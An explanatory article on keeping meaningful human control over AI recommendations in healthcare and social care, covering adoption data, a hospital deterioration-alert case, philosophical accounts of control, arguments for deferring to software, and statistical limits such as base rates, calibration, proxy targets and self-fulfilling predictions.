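# Meaningful human control over AI recommendations in healthcare and social care

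## AI recommendations in health and social care, and the points where staff can intervene

Hospitals, clinics, local councils and care homes use artificial intelligence (AI) to advise staff on decisions about people's care. The software may mark a possible fracture on an X-ray, estimate which patients on a ward will soon get worse, or draft a care plan for an older person living alone. An AI recommendation is any output that proposes or shapes a decision about someone's care, including scores, alerts, diagnoses, plans and summaries of records. Laws and professional rules usually leave the final decision to a human, but that person may not be able to use this authority effectively. Meaningful human control means that people can understand, change and answer for what a system does, beyond being formally present.

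Social care is the practical and protective help that people receive when they cannot manage safely without it. For adults, it means help with washing, dressing and meals at home, support for disabled people, and places in care homes. For children, it means helping struggling families, investigating suspected abuse or neglect (child protection), and providing foster or residential care when a child cannot stay at home. In England, local councils hold most of the legal duties, while companies and charities provide much of the care. Americans more often call these services long-term care and child welfare.

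A doctor who suspects a blood infection has a fairly narrow question to answer, and laboratory results and the patient's progress usually help to settle it within a few days. A social worker judging whether a child is safe at home, or whether a man with dementia can go on living alone, has to consider how people will live for months or years. The evidence comes from visits, conversations and other agencies' files, and relatives often dispute it. The decision also changes what happens next, so nobody finds out whether a child who went into foster care would have come to harm at home. Most patients seek treatment, but many parents in child protection cases never asked for a social worker. Many decisions in adult social care are mainly about how many hours of help a public body will pay for.

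### What the systems produce, and how widely staff use them

The best national figures come from American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses survey answers from 2,203 hospitals to estimate that 81% used some form of AI in 2025. It estimates that 69% used predictive AI, which estimates what is true or will happen, and 77% used generative AI, which writes text.

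Some systems classify images, and 55% of the hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images such as X-rays. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) describes a similar system for social care. Software analyses a person's face for muscle movements that indicate pain, a caregiver adds observations of behaviour, and the software calculates a pain score. The system is meant for people who cannot say that they are in pain, so they also cannot easily correct the score.

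Risk prediction is the most common use of predictive AI, with 70% of hospitals using AI to predict the course of inpatients' illness, for instance to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A smaller share, 41%, used it to recommend treatments, a category that includes searching for similar patients and how they fared. Doctors report less use of this kind. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians used at least one AI tool in their practice, but only 17% used one that assists with diagnosis. The two surveys are consistent because a hospital counts as a user even if only one department has the tool.

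Other systems allocate help, such as Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses an assessor's answers about an older person to assign one of eight levels of funding for support at home. HelloCare (2025) reports that the government department in charge insists the tool is a rule-based process, not AI. This distinction affects how the tool can go wrong but matters less for human control, since staff face an automated output about a person's care either way.

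Sensors can monitor people continuously. In some care homes, acoustic monitors detect disturbances at night and alert staff, who can then make fewer of the routine checks that would wake residents. Other sensors track breathing and heart rate, or changes in how a person walks. Thirty-nine percent of American hospitals used AI to monitor health, including through wearable devices.

The most widespread use is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which 73% of hospitals had. Social workers have an equivalent in Magic Notes, which 28 authorities piloted before a wider rollout, according to CYP Now's *Responsible use of AI in social work with children and families*. A third of hospitals also used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. Notes and summaries contain no visible advice, but they still shape decisions, because the next person often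 reads the summary instead of the record and cannot weigh a fact that the software left out.

Data on AI use outside hospitals are more limited. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* cites US Census Bureau data showing that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses, a category that includes small practices and care agencies, used AI in early autumn 2026. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) covers English councils. Of the councils using or exploring AI, 44% had applied it in adults' health and social care and 31% in children's. Only 20% had any predictive system, while 83% had generative ones. Just a third of councils replied, and the Local Government Association cautions against treating them as representative. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports that 30% of the 861 practitioners who responded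 used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% in September 2024.

*AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. The Department of Health and Social Care says that many adult care providers do not yet use any AI. The government acknowledges in the Department for Education's *AI and other digital technology in children's social care* (2026) that it has limited information about the use of AI in children's services. Rough figures exist for how many American hospitals use a risk score, but not for how many English child protection teams do.

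### One alert, from data to bedside

According to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate (become dangerously sicker) during their stay, and staff often respond late. The Epic Deterioration Index is a statistical model for spotting such patients earlier. Its maker, Epic Systems, is the leading American supplier of electronic health records. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) examines its introduction on four general wards at Stanford Hospital in California.

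Staff can first intervene when deciding whether to buy a model or switch it on. This may hardly feel like a decision, because the model often comes with the record system. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record supplier. Managers at this stage can ask what the model predicts. The Epic index predicts any of four events: a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiac arrest, or death. Staff decide on the first two, so the model reflects past habits of calling for help as well as how ill patients were.

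Managers can also check whether the model works on their own patients. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 outside evaluations of these models. They measured how reliably a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The deterioration index scored 0.79, close to Epic's own figure of 0.80. The first version of Epic's sepsis model scored 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Stanford tested the deterioration index on 6,232 of its own patients before using it. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 71% of hospitals had checked all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had checked them for bias.

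Someone then has to set the threshold, which is the score on the 0 to 100 index at which the software sends an alert. Sensitivity is the share of patients who will deteriorate who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients who will not deteriorate who don't trigger one. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who go on to deteriorate, and it can be low even for a decent model because deterioration is rare. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed patients. In one group of hospitals in the review by Patel and colleagues, raising the threshold from 41 to 54 increased the positive predictive value from 6% to 14% but cut sensitivity from 50% to 24%.

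Stanford chose an alert threshold of 65 on the deterioration index, where its validation study put both positive predictive value and sensitivity at 20%. On those figures, 80% of alerts are false alarms and 80% of deteriorations trigger no alert. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, a study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, used 60 for the same index. Choosing a threshold means weighing missed patients against nurses' time, and the same threshold may strike a quite different balance at another hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer version of Epic's sepsis model in four health systems, each of which had tuned it to local data. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare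 in Atlanta needed 37.

The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from 31 measures in the record, some of which staff supply. At the two hospitals in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, which use a different scoring system, a bedside monitor or a nurse enters the vital signs. A nurse who sees an implausible oxygen reading can take it again before it distorts the score, which is probably the easiest correction to make at any stage.

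When a patient's score on the Stanford wards reached 65, the patient's nurse and physician both received an alert prompting them to hold a short structured discussion, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before an output takes effect. The term applies however well or badly that person reviews the output. The nurse and physician could pause, holding back action on the alert until they had checked it, or override it by deciding differently from its recommendation. Since Stanford required no specific action, an override might consist of carrying on as before, and nobody could later distinguish that from neglect unless someone had recorded the reason.

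Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it, is the obvious danger at this point. It can also affect staff when the software gives no alert. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient with a score of 40 may be reassured by the low number, although at Stanford's threshold the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a patient is safe. Staff need to be able to call for help even when the software has flagged nothing.

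To test whether the arrangement helped patients, Gallo and colleagues compared patients whose highest score was just above 65 with similar patients just below it, who triggered no alert. They estimated that the alert and discussion together cut calls to the rapid response team, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests by 10.4 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The result lost statistical significance when they included patients further from the threshold, and they found no clear effect on deaths. They also could not separate the effect of the model from that of the conversation it prompted. The finding is therefore evidence for the alert and discussion combined, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from two professionals stopping to talk about a patient.

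Other hospitals attach different rules to similar scores. The system in *Clinician perspectives* ties higher scores to set responses, up to immediately calling an emergency team. The Korean hospitals in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* showed alerts to nurses and doctors but did not require a response. Staff's freedom to disagree depends at least as much on these local rules as on the model.

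In Australian home care, Liao writes in *Aged Care Guide*, assessors cannot change the funding level that the tool assigns, even when their professional judgement is that it is wrong. Early official guidance had promised an override, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing removed it before launch. Internal papers that the department (2026) released describe officials called assessment delegates, who formally decide each person's level but must follow the methods in the rules. The department has since begun to let assessors reopen and amend an assessment, a change that sector experts call a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Staff can therefore correct the information used in the calculation but still cannot reject the result, so the change does little to help an assessor who thinks every answer is accurate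 but the funding level is wrong.

### Why bodies and families demand more justification

Some decisions in health and social care cannot be reversed. A surgeon cannot put back a healthy organ after removing it, and a court can send a toddler home from foster care but cannot restore the year she spent away from her family. Most automated decisions are easy to reverse, such as when a bank wrongly blocks a card and then unblocks it.

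People have a claim over their own bodies even when nobody has made a mistake. Under English law, a doctor who treats a capable adult against their will commits a battery, however sound the diagnosis. An accurate AI recommendation can show that a treatment would probably help, but not whether anyone may give it. Restraint raises the same problem more acutely because it takes away a person's liberty, often when that person is least able to object. Monitoring is gentler but constant. A bedroom sensor intrudes every night, while the fall it is meant to detect may never happen. The fair comparison is with what staff would otherwise do, and a care worker opening the door every two hours also intrudes.

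When the state separates a family, it acts against the parents' wishes and on behalf of a child who may be too young to have a say. An English court can place a child in a council's care only if it finds that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Because the court may have to judge what is likely, its decision is partly a prediction, which is one reason risk scores attract interest in this field. But a parent has no way to contest a statistic about families who resemble hers, as she could contest a claim that she left her son alone overnight.

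None of this creates a presumption against acting, because children die in homes where social workers decided to leave them, and patients die of sepsis that nobody caught. One can fairly argue that higher stakes make it more important to use whichever procedure makes the fewest errors, and that staff's power to override software is a hazard if the software errs less often than they do. This argument is strong where everyone agrees on the outcome and can measure it, as with sepsis, but much weaker where people disagree about what a good outcome would be, as when an 85-year-old woman keeps falling and wants to stay in her own house.

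## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In the 2010s many governments agreed that people should keep some control over such weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group, argued that humans, not computers, should control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Engineers and lawmakers still had little idea what such control required of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out what they call the first full philosophical account. Later writers on healthcare who explain the idea in any detail usually start from their account.

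### Tracking and tracing

A person can be in the loop without being in control. She may be able to change only a minor part of the process, or have too little information and too few options to do anything useful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on.

Meaningful control requires more than deliberately contributing to the outcome. A social worker who signs a risk assessment helps decide what happens to a family, but she cannot judge the score if nobody has told her that it ignores records from other councils. More serious kinds of legal responsibility, especially in criminal law, usually require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing someone who lacked them would be unfair, and a court might well refuse.

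The account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. A severe fear of open spaces can block that response, so that someone sees good reason to go outside and help a stranger but cannot do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from one mind to an arrangement of people, software and rules, and derive two conditions that any such arrangement must meet.

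Tracking is the condition that the system responds to the human reasons relevant in the situation. The test, taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is whether the system would take an action if there were a reason for it, and would not take it if that reason were absent. A system can produce good results and still fail this test. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It did well on similar pictures, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

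The tracing condition requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person, such as a designer, manager or user, who knows what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them to account for its effects. This condition can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its effects, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

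Both conditions apply to a treatment recommendation that ignores what a patient has said she wants. Suppose a violin maker with bowel cancer tells her oncologist that she would accept a shorter life to keep the feeling in her fingers. The hospital's software ranks chemotherapy options by expected survival, and its top option is a combination that often damages the nerves in the hands.

The software would have produced the same ranking if the patient had asked for the longest possible life, so it does not track her reasons. But the tracking condition applies to the whole arrangement, including the oncologist. If he remembers their conversation and prescribes something else, her treatment does depend on her priorities. This safeguard fails whenever a busy doctor signs an order that the software has already filled in. Entering her priority as an input that changes the ranking would be more reliable.

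Tracing depends on who knows that the ranking is based only on survival. The developers know this but may expect doctors to adjust for patients' wishes. The oncologist knows he is responsible for the treatment, but may assume that a "personalised" recommendation already includes those wishes. A plain warning on the screen could correct that assumption, but it would not guarantee tracking, because an oncologist could read it and still prescribe the top option.

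The account does not specify whose reasons a system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system may be under meaningful human control without tracking its user's reasons, provided it tracks those of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. They also accept that a controlled system may pursue bad goals. Australia's home care tool, whose funding levels assessors cannot reject, plausibly responds to the reasons of the officials who wrote its rules. It might therefore count as being under meaningful human control even though neither the assessor nor the older person has meaningful control over it. The older person's needs seem to be the relevant reasons, but that judgment depends on a view about what care is for, which the definition does not supply.

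### How health researchers use the idea

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) describes meaningful human control as a concept that is still relatively vague and contested in law. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) found the same in health research. Hille and colleagues searched five databases for works up to late September 2021 that combined the exact phrase "meaningful human control" with a health term, and added an existing collection of AI ethics guidelines. This gave them 42 records, more than 80% of them from 2019 or later.

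They then sorted 168 passages under headings such as who exercises control, when, and for what purpose. Under each heading, between 103 and 161 passages specified nothing. For example, 124 gave no purpose. Of the 42 records, 28 had only one or two paragraphs on the subject, and just eight mentioned tracking or tracing. The search would have missed work on the same problem under other names, such as "human oversight", and it included no terms for social care. The results are good evidence that health writers use the phrase "meaningful human control" loosely, but not that they have neglected the problem.

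Hille and colleagues propose dividing control into enabling, exercising and evaluating it. In their sample, designers most often enabled control and clinicians most often exercised it, while few passages named anyone who would evaluate it. The division also suits social care. When a care home installs acoustic monitors, the manager enables control by setting their sensitivity and the number of night staff, and the care worker on duty exercises it. Somebody else would have to evaluate whether that worker could, in practice, look in on a resident when the monitor had detected nothing.

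They also warn that organisations could use the label "meaningful human control" to justify a system that should not be used at all, even if people have full control over it.

### Different purposes need different designs

The idea of meaningful human control is vague partly because the purpose of the control is left unstated. *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (Davidovic, 2023) distinguishes five purposes and argues that each affects where in the process the human should be and what that person needs to know.

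If the purpose of human control is safety, the human's role should depend only on evidence of what is safest. The best arrangement may be for a person to make the final decision, to supervise the system, or only to decide whether to deploy it. Users may only need to be told when not to trust the system. A radiographer could safely use a fracture detector she does not understand, provided she knows, for example, that it often fails on young children's bones.

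Responsibility must be clearly assigned to someone, though Davidovic allows that even an arbitrary assignment may be enough. That person must know enough to form a justified belief about the output, or ignorance might excuse them. The requirements for dignity are stricter about where the human is in the process. On most accounts, a human must be the last link before a grave harm, even when the machine is just as accurate. Davidovic suggests that similar concerns may apply to end-of-life decisions and to the distribution of medical resources and social services.

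Control can also serve consent and democratic engagement, which require the people affected to understand enough to agree to, refuse or challenge a result. The fifth purpose is institutional stability, where the appearance of control may be enough to keep the public's trust. Davidovic does not say whether this is a good reason. In care it looks like a poor one, because a mother who believes a social worker weighed the evidence, when he only approved a score, has been misled about a decision she might have contested.

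Experiments can test the claim that human review makes decisions worse by measuring whether overrides of AI recommendations raise or lower accuracy. If overrides lower accuracy, the safety argument for them fails, but patients still have a claim to refuse treatment, and families still have a claim to a decision-maker who can be held accountable.

### Proposals for care

In *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making*, Braun, Hummel and colleagues (2020) note that clinical decisions are hard even without AI, because evidence is imperfect, information is unequally shared and time is short. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) find three elements in Braun and colleagues' account of control. An accountable human should be in the loop, patients should have a say in how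 others use their data, and clinicians should decide when to follow or depart from a recommendation.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object that this gives no way to tell whether the clinicians using a particular system control it. The patient's role also seems too small. The violin maker could approve every use of her records and still get the wrong drug, because controlling her data doesn't give her a say in the treatment decision.

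Doctors also need norms for disagreeing with software. *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor* (Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel, 2022) uses examples from breast cancer care to illustrate three kinds of conflict between doctor and software. In the first, a mistake, the doctor has copied a patient's treatment history wrongly. In the second, a malfunction, the software has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no symptoms. Only the third is a meaningful disagreement. The software finds early cancer and the doctor finds none, but she can see how the software reached its result and is not certain enough to dismiss it.

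Kempt and colleagues give the doctor the final decision and a "prerogative to be wrong", because software cannot take responsibility. In return, the doctor must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable diagnosis, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's second opinion. They worry that doctors will otherwise stop proposing rare diagnoses, or will wait for the software's diagnosis and then agree with it.

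The scheme is hard to apply in practice because a doctor often cannot tell at the time whether she faces a malfunction or a meaningful disagreement. The duty to give reasons could also backfire. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, warn that software that prompts staff for a justification only when they disagree can push them to accept. Asking for a short reason either way would preserve the duty without making agreement the easier option.

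Norms of disagreement do little to help patients whom nobody believes. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that control requires epistemic justice, meaning that people get the credibility they deserve as sources of knowledge. A system cannot track a patient's reasons if staff discount them or never hear them.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use the example of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, a class of strong painkillers. Its inputs are not fully public, but they report that these include criminal records and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy, which are normal for rural patients. In one study they cite, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for drugs had cancer. They also describe a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, whose hospital saw her high score and discharged her without letting her explain. Her record had wrongly included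 her pet's medication.

Doctors are formally allowed to prescribe despite a high score, but they risk legal liability and even their licence to practise. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio identify three ways in which patients' reasons then go unheard. Staff treat patients as sources of data instead of people with something to say, patients lose confidence in their ability to contribute, and patients keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. The first has the best evidence, since other studies have found that clinicians cut conversations short or refuse prescriptions after seeing a worrying record. The effects on patients' confidence and willingness to speak are plausible but largely inferred. The argument matters more for treating pain or assessing how much help a disabled person needs than for reading X-rays, where patients have less to add.

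The most ambitious of these proposals, by Omeljančiuk and colleagues, starts from the purpose of medicine. It builds on the work of the physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an internal morality because its practitioners commit themselves to the good of the sick person. A clinician must ask what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two questions. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the third requires practical wisdom and a relationship with the patient, and that no AI system can bear responsibility for the answer.

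Omeljančiuk and colleagues derive five requirements. Clinical judgement has to take priority over software, and nobody should force clinicians to follow its output. Clinicians need to understand a system's outputs well enough to judge where they do not fit, and patients should know when AI is involved. Finally, clinicians should keep authority over which of the available tools they use, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues think a patient's right to consent should not limit that authority. This last requirement is hard to reconcile with giving patients control.

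The argument shows why a prediction cannot settle what to do, but not that hurried clinicians exercise practical wisdom. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede that clinicians are prone to bias and fatigue. The argument also applies only partly to social work. A doctor usually serves one patient, but a child protection worker has duties to the child, the parents and the public body that employs her. Their interests may conflict, so no single person's good can guide every decision she makes.

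### The case for deferring by default

If a system is demonstrably more reliable than the person using it, that person's judgement may only add errors. In an invented example, a doctor and a program answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The program is wrong about 10, the doctor about 20, and both are wrong about the same 5. So they disagree about 20 patients, and the program is right about 15 of them. A doctor who always defers gets 90 answers right, while one who overrides a random half of the disagreements gets 85 on average. Overriding helps only if she can pick out the cases where she is more likely to be right.

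*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects the strict conclusion that a program's output should replace the user's own reasons. The output may not account for something the user knows. The program also gives few of the signs, such as hesitation or faulty logic, that help people notice when an expert is beyond their competence. If a doctor abandons her own reasoning for an unexplained recommendation, she has nothing left to check it against.

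Lange would instead have users defer to an AI recommendation unless the question lies outside the area where testers have validated the system, evidence shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange describes the output as one reason to weigh among others. In practice the rule comes closer to replacing the user's judgment with the output, because a user who finds no exception defers.

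Under this rule, the violin maker can still make her choice. Her wish is not evidence against the survival estimate, so the oncologist can accept the estimate completely and still prescribe a different drug. Decisions in care often depend on more than the facts, so deferring on the facts does not settle them.

On a purely factual question, such as whether a bone is broken, the user keeps much less control. She can no longer override the program on a hunch, and her disagreement does not count as a rival authority if she is less reliable than the program. She can still spot exceptions, but only if she knows which patients the developers tested the program on and where it tends to fail, and examines the patient closely enough to notice what it missed. Lange thinks that looking for exceptions will maintain users' skills. That seems optimistic if they defer almost every time, though experiments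 on deference can test it.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that a tool's accuracy creates a duty to use it, but not to defer to it. This reply works well for deciding what should be done for a patient, but is weaker for deciding whether a bone is broken, where human interpretation that does not improve accuracy only adds errors.

Default deference and meaningful control are therefore compatible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves discuss pilots, who by default defer to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies but can override them. Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems met the standard for deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools came close. The case for deferring will grow as systems improve. In child protection, the main obstacle is that a council cannot easily show that a system is more reliable than its social workers, because nobody learns what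 would have happened to removed children had they stayed with their families.

### What the person in control needs

These accounts all imply that someone in control needs relevant information, competence, authority and time, and must be answerable. Different people can meet some of these requirements. For example, a hospital's data team can check a model for its nurses. But tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it, so an organisation cannot completely separate understanding from responsibility.

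To exercise meaningful control, staff need to know what the software predicts, what it leaves out and where it has failed. They also need an account from the person receiving care or their family, which they will get only by asking for it and taking it seriously.

Competence is the ability to use that information, for instance to recognise that a score does not fit a particular patient. Giving someone a formal duty does not make them competent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders could assess everything that official procedures require them to, and they call for training that makes users aware of a system's limits and their own responsibility.

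Authority means being able to reject or change the result without an unreasonable penalty. Australian assessors lack even the formal power to do this. American doctors who use NarxCare have that formal power, but may risk their careers if they exercise it.

People need time to judge a recommendation rather than just sign it off. According to a paper on surgical robots quoted by Hille and colleagues, the word "meaningful" is meant to exclude perfunctory approval by people without the time or grounds for an informed decision. The time needed depends on the task. A nurse may be able to check an implausible oxygen reading in a minute, but a social worker may need another home visit to question a risk score.

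Answerability means that someone must explain the decision and accept the consequences. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that only humans can do this, because moral responsibility requires awareness of one's own capacity to decide. A hospital can suspend or reprogram faulty software to prevent further harm, but nobody would hold the software morally responsible. Organisations can assign answerability without the other four capacities. Omeljančiuk and colleagues borrow the term "responsibility choreography" for arrangements in which clinicians are still blamed for decisions they no longer have the power to make.

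## What an algorithmic prediction can and cannot say about one person

Staff who review an AI recommendation usually see a number or a label next to a person's name. It summarises what happened to other people with similar records. For several reasons, that summary is not enough to justify a decision about this person, and some of those reasons apply even when the software works as intended.

### Base rates

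The base rate is how common a condition is among the people a service checks. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people for a condition that 2% of them have, using software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of the 200 people with the condition, the software flags 160 and misses 40. Of the 9,800 without it, the software clears 8,820 and flags 980. In total, 160 of the 1,140 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%.

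The flag is informative because it raises a person's risk from 2% to 14%, while the risk for someone without a flag falls below 0.5%. Many people would guess that a flagged person's risk is nearer 80%, because they confuse the share of ill people whom the software flags with the share of flagged people who are ill.

The same software would do much better in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients had the condition. There it would flag 1,600 people correctly and 800 wrongly, for a positive predictive value of 67%. A care home can therefore learn little about its own alerts from a hospital's figure. More accurate software also helps, but for half the flags to be correct at a base rate of 2%, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 98.4%.

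Whether 14% is enough depends on what staff would do next. It easily justifies repeating a blood test but would be a very poor reason to take a child from her parents, so the same arithmetic matters a great deal for child-protection scores.

### What calibration leaves open

Many systems give a percentage instead of a flag. A model is calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk have the outcome. Calibration is valuable, but it describes how accurate the percentages are across a group, not for any one person.

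In a hypothetical group of 100 older people, 20 will fall within a year. A model that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to help. A second model uses age. It gives 30% to the 50 oldest people, of whom 15 fall, and 10% to the other 50, of whom 5 fall. A third model uses walking speed. It gives 35% to the 40 slowest walkers, of whom 14 fall, and 10% to the other 60, of whom 6 fall. All three are calibrated, because the risk given to each group matches the share who fall. Yet a 91-year-old who walks briskly has a predicted risk of 20%, 30% or 10%, depending on which model her council uses.

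None of these figures is a mistake, because she belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A model that used both age and walking speed would be more informative, but with enough added details, nobody in the data would resemble her. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls people "observationally identical" if they share the same values on everything a model uses. At best, a model can estimate the average outcome among such people, whose actual outcomes may vary widely.

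If a model is calibrated, its percentage is a sensible starting point for a reviewer who knows nothing else about the person. A reviewer who knows something relevant that the model does not use, such as that the person fainted twice last week, has good reason to adjust that estimate. A model that is calibrated across everyone may also be miscalibrated within a smaller group. For example, it can underestimate risk for wheelchair users and slightly overestimate it for everyone else, so that the errors cancel out overall.

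### Proxy targets

A model can only predict something that somebody has recorded. Developers often have no record of what staff care about, so they choose a proxy target, a recorded quantity that stands in for it.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm widely used in the United States to choose patients with complex health needs for extra help. It predicted health care costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients have less access to care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing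 this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A nurse checking these scores one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the problem. Each score could fit the patient's record, and the problem appeared only when researchers compared groups of patients on a measure of illness. A more accurate model would not have helped, because it would have predicted costs more precisely. The model had to predict something other than costs, and the people who design or buy the system are responsible for that choice.

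Every alternative is also a proxy to some extent. Recorded diagnoses, for instance, depend on a patient having seen a doctor. Social care has the same problem, and it may be worse there. A model trained on council-funded hours of home care would reflect past budgets as well as need, and a woman whose daughter had provided all her care unpaid would appear to need very little.

### Predictions and treatment decisions

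*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose workings are hard to inspect. On one set of patients, a neural network scored 0.86 on a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. Another system in the project, which expressed its results as readable rules, produced the odd rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

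Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions might have sent these patients home, where they would have been in much more danger than average.

The project could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma, but it rejected the network and used logistic regression instead, because nobody could tell what similar patterns the network contained, perhaps about pregnant women. Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model from the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they compared it with. This model also treated asthma as lowering a patient's risk, but a doctor could see the effect on a graph and delete or reverse it.

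Readability is a limited safeguard because doctors may not recognise every misleading pattern in a model. Any doctor knows that asthma does not protect against pneumonia, but far fewer would be sure about a history of chest pain. The same model rated both chest pain and chronic lung disease as protective. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but said that somebody would need to investigate.

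In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) pointed out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know how a patient would fare with and without it. The difference may be small for a patient at high risk and large for one at low risk. Finding it requires a randomised trial or strong assumptions about why earlier doctors treated some patients and not others.

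### Self-fulfilling predictions

When staff act on a prediction, they change the results that others later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit and keeps treating those who do not.

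A hypothetical example shows what happens to the model's accuracy. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. While the hospital treats everyone, 60% of the survivors have slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who die have fast-growing ones. For a model that sorts patients into just two groups, the ranking score is the average of these two shares, or 0.60.

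Under the new policy, 80 patients survive, 60 of them (75%) with slow-growing tumours, and 120 die, 80 of them (67%) with fast-growing tumours. The score rises to 0.71, so the model looks better even though 20 more patients have died within six months. Doctors on the ward would get the same false reassurance, because they would see the patients with the worst predictions die.

A calibration check would reveal this harm, since the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But good calibration does not prove that a model benefits patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either doctors have not changed how they treat patients or the changes have made no difference to outcomes. The proof covers a simple case, with two kinds of patient, a fixed threshold and a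 hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

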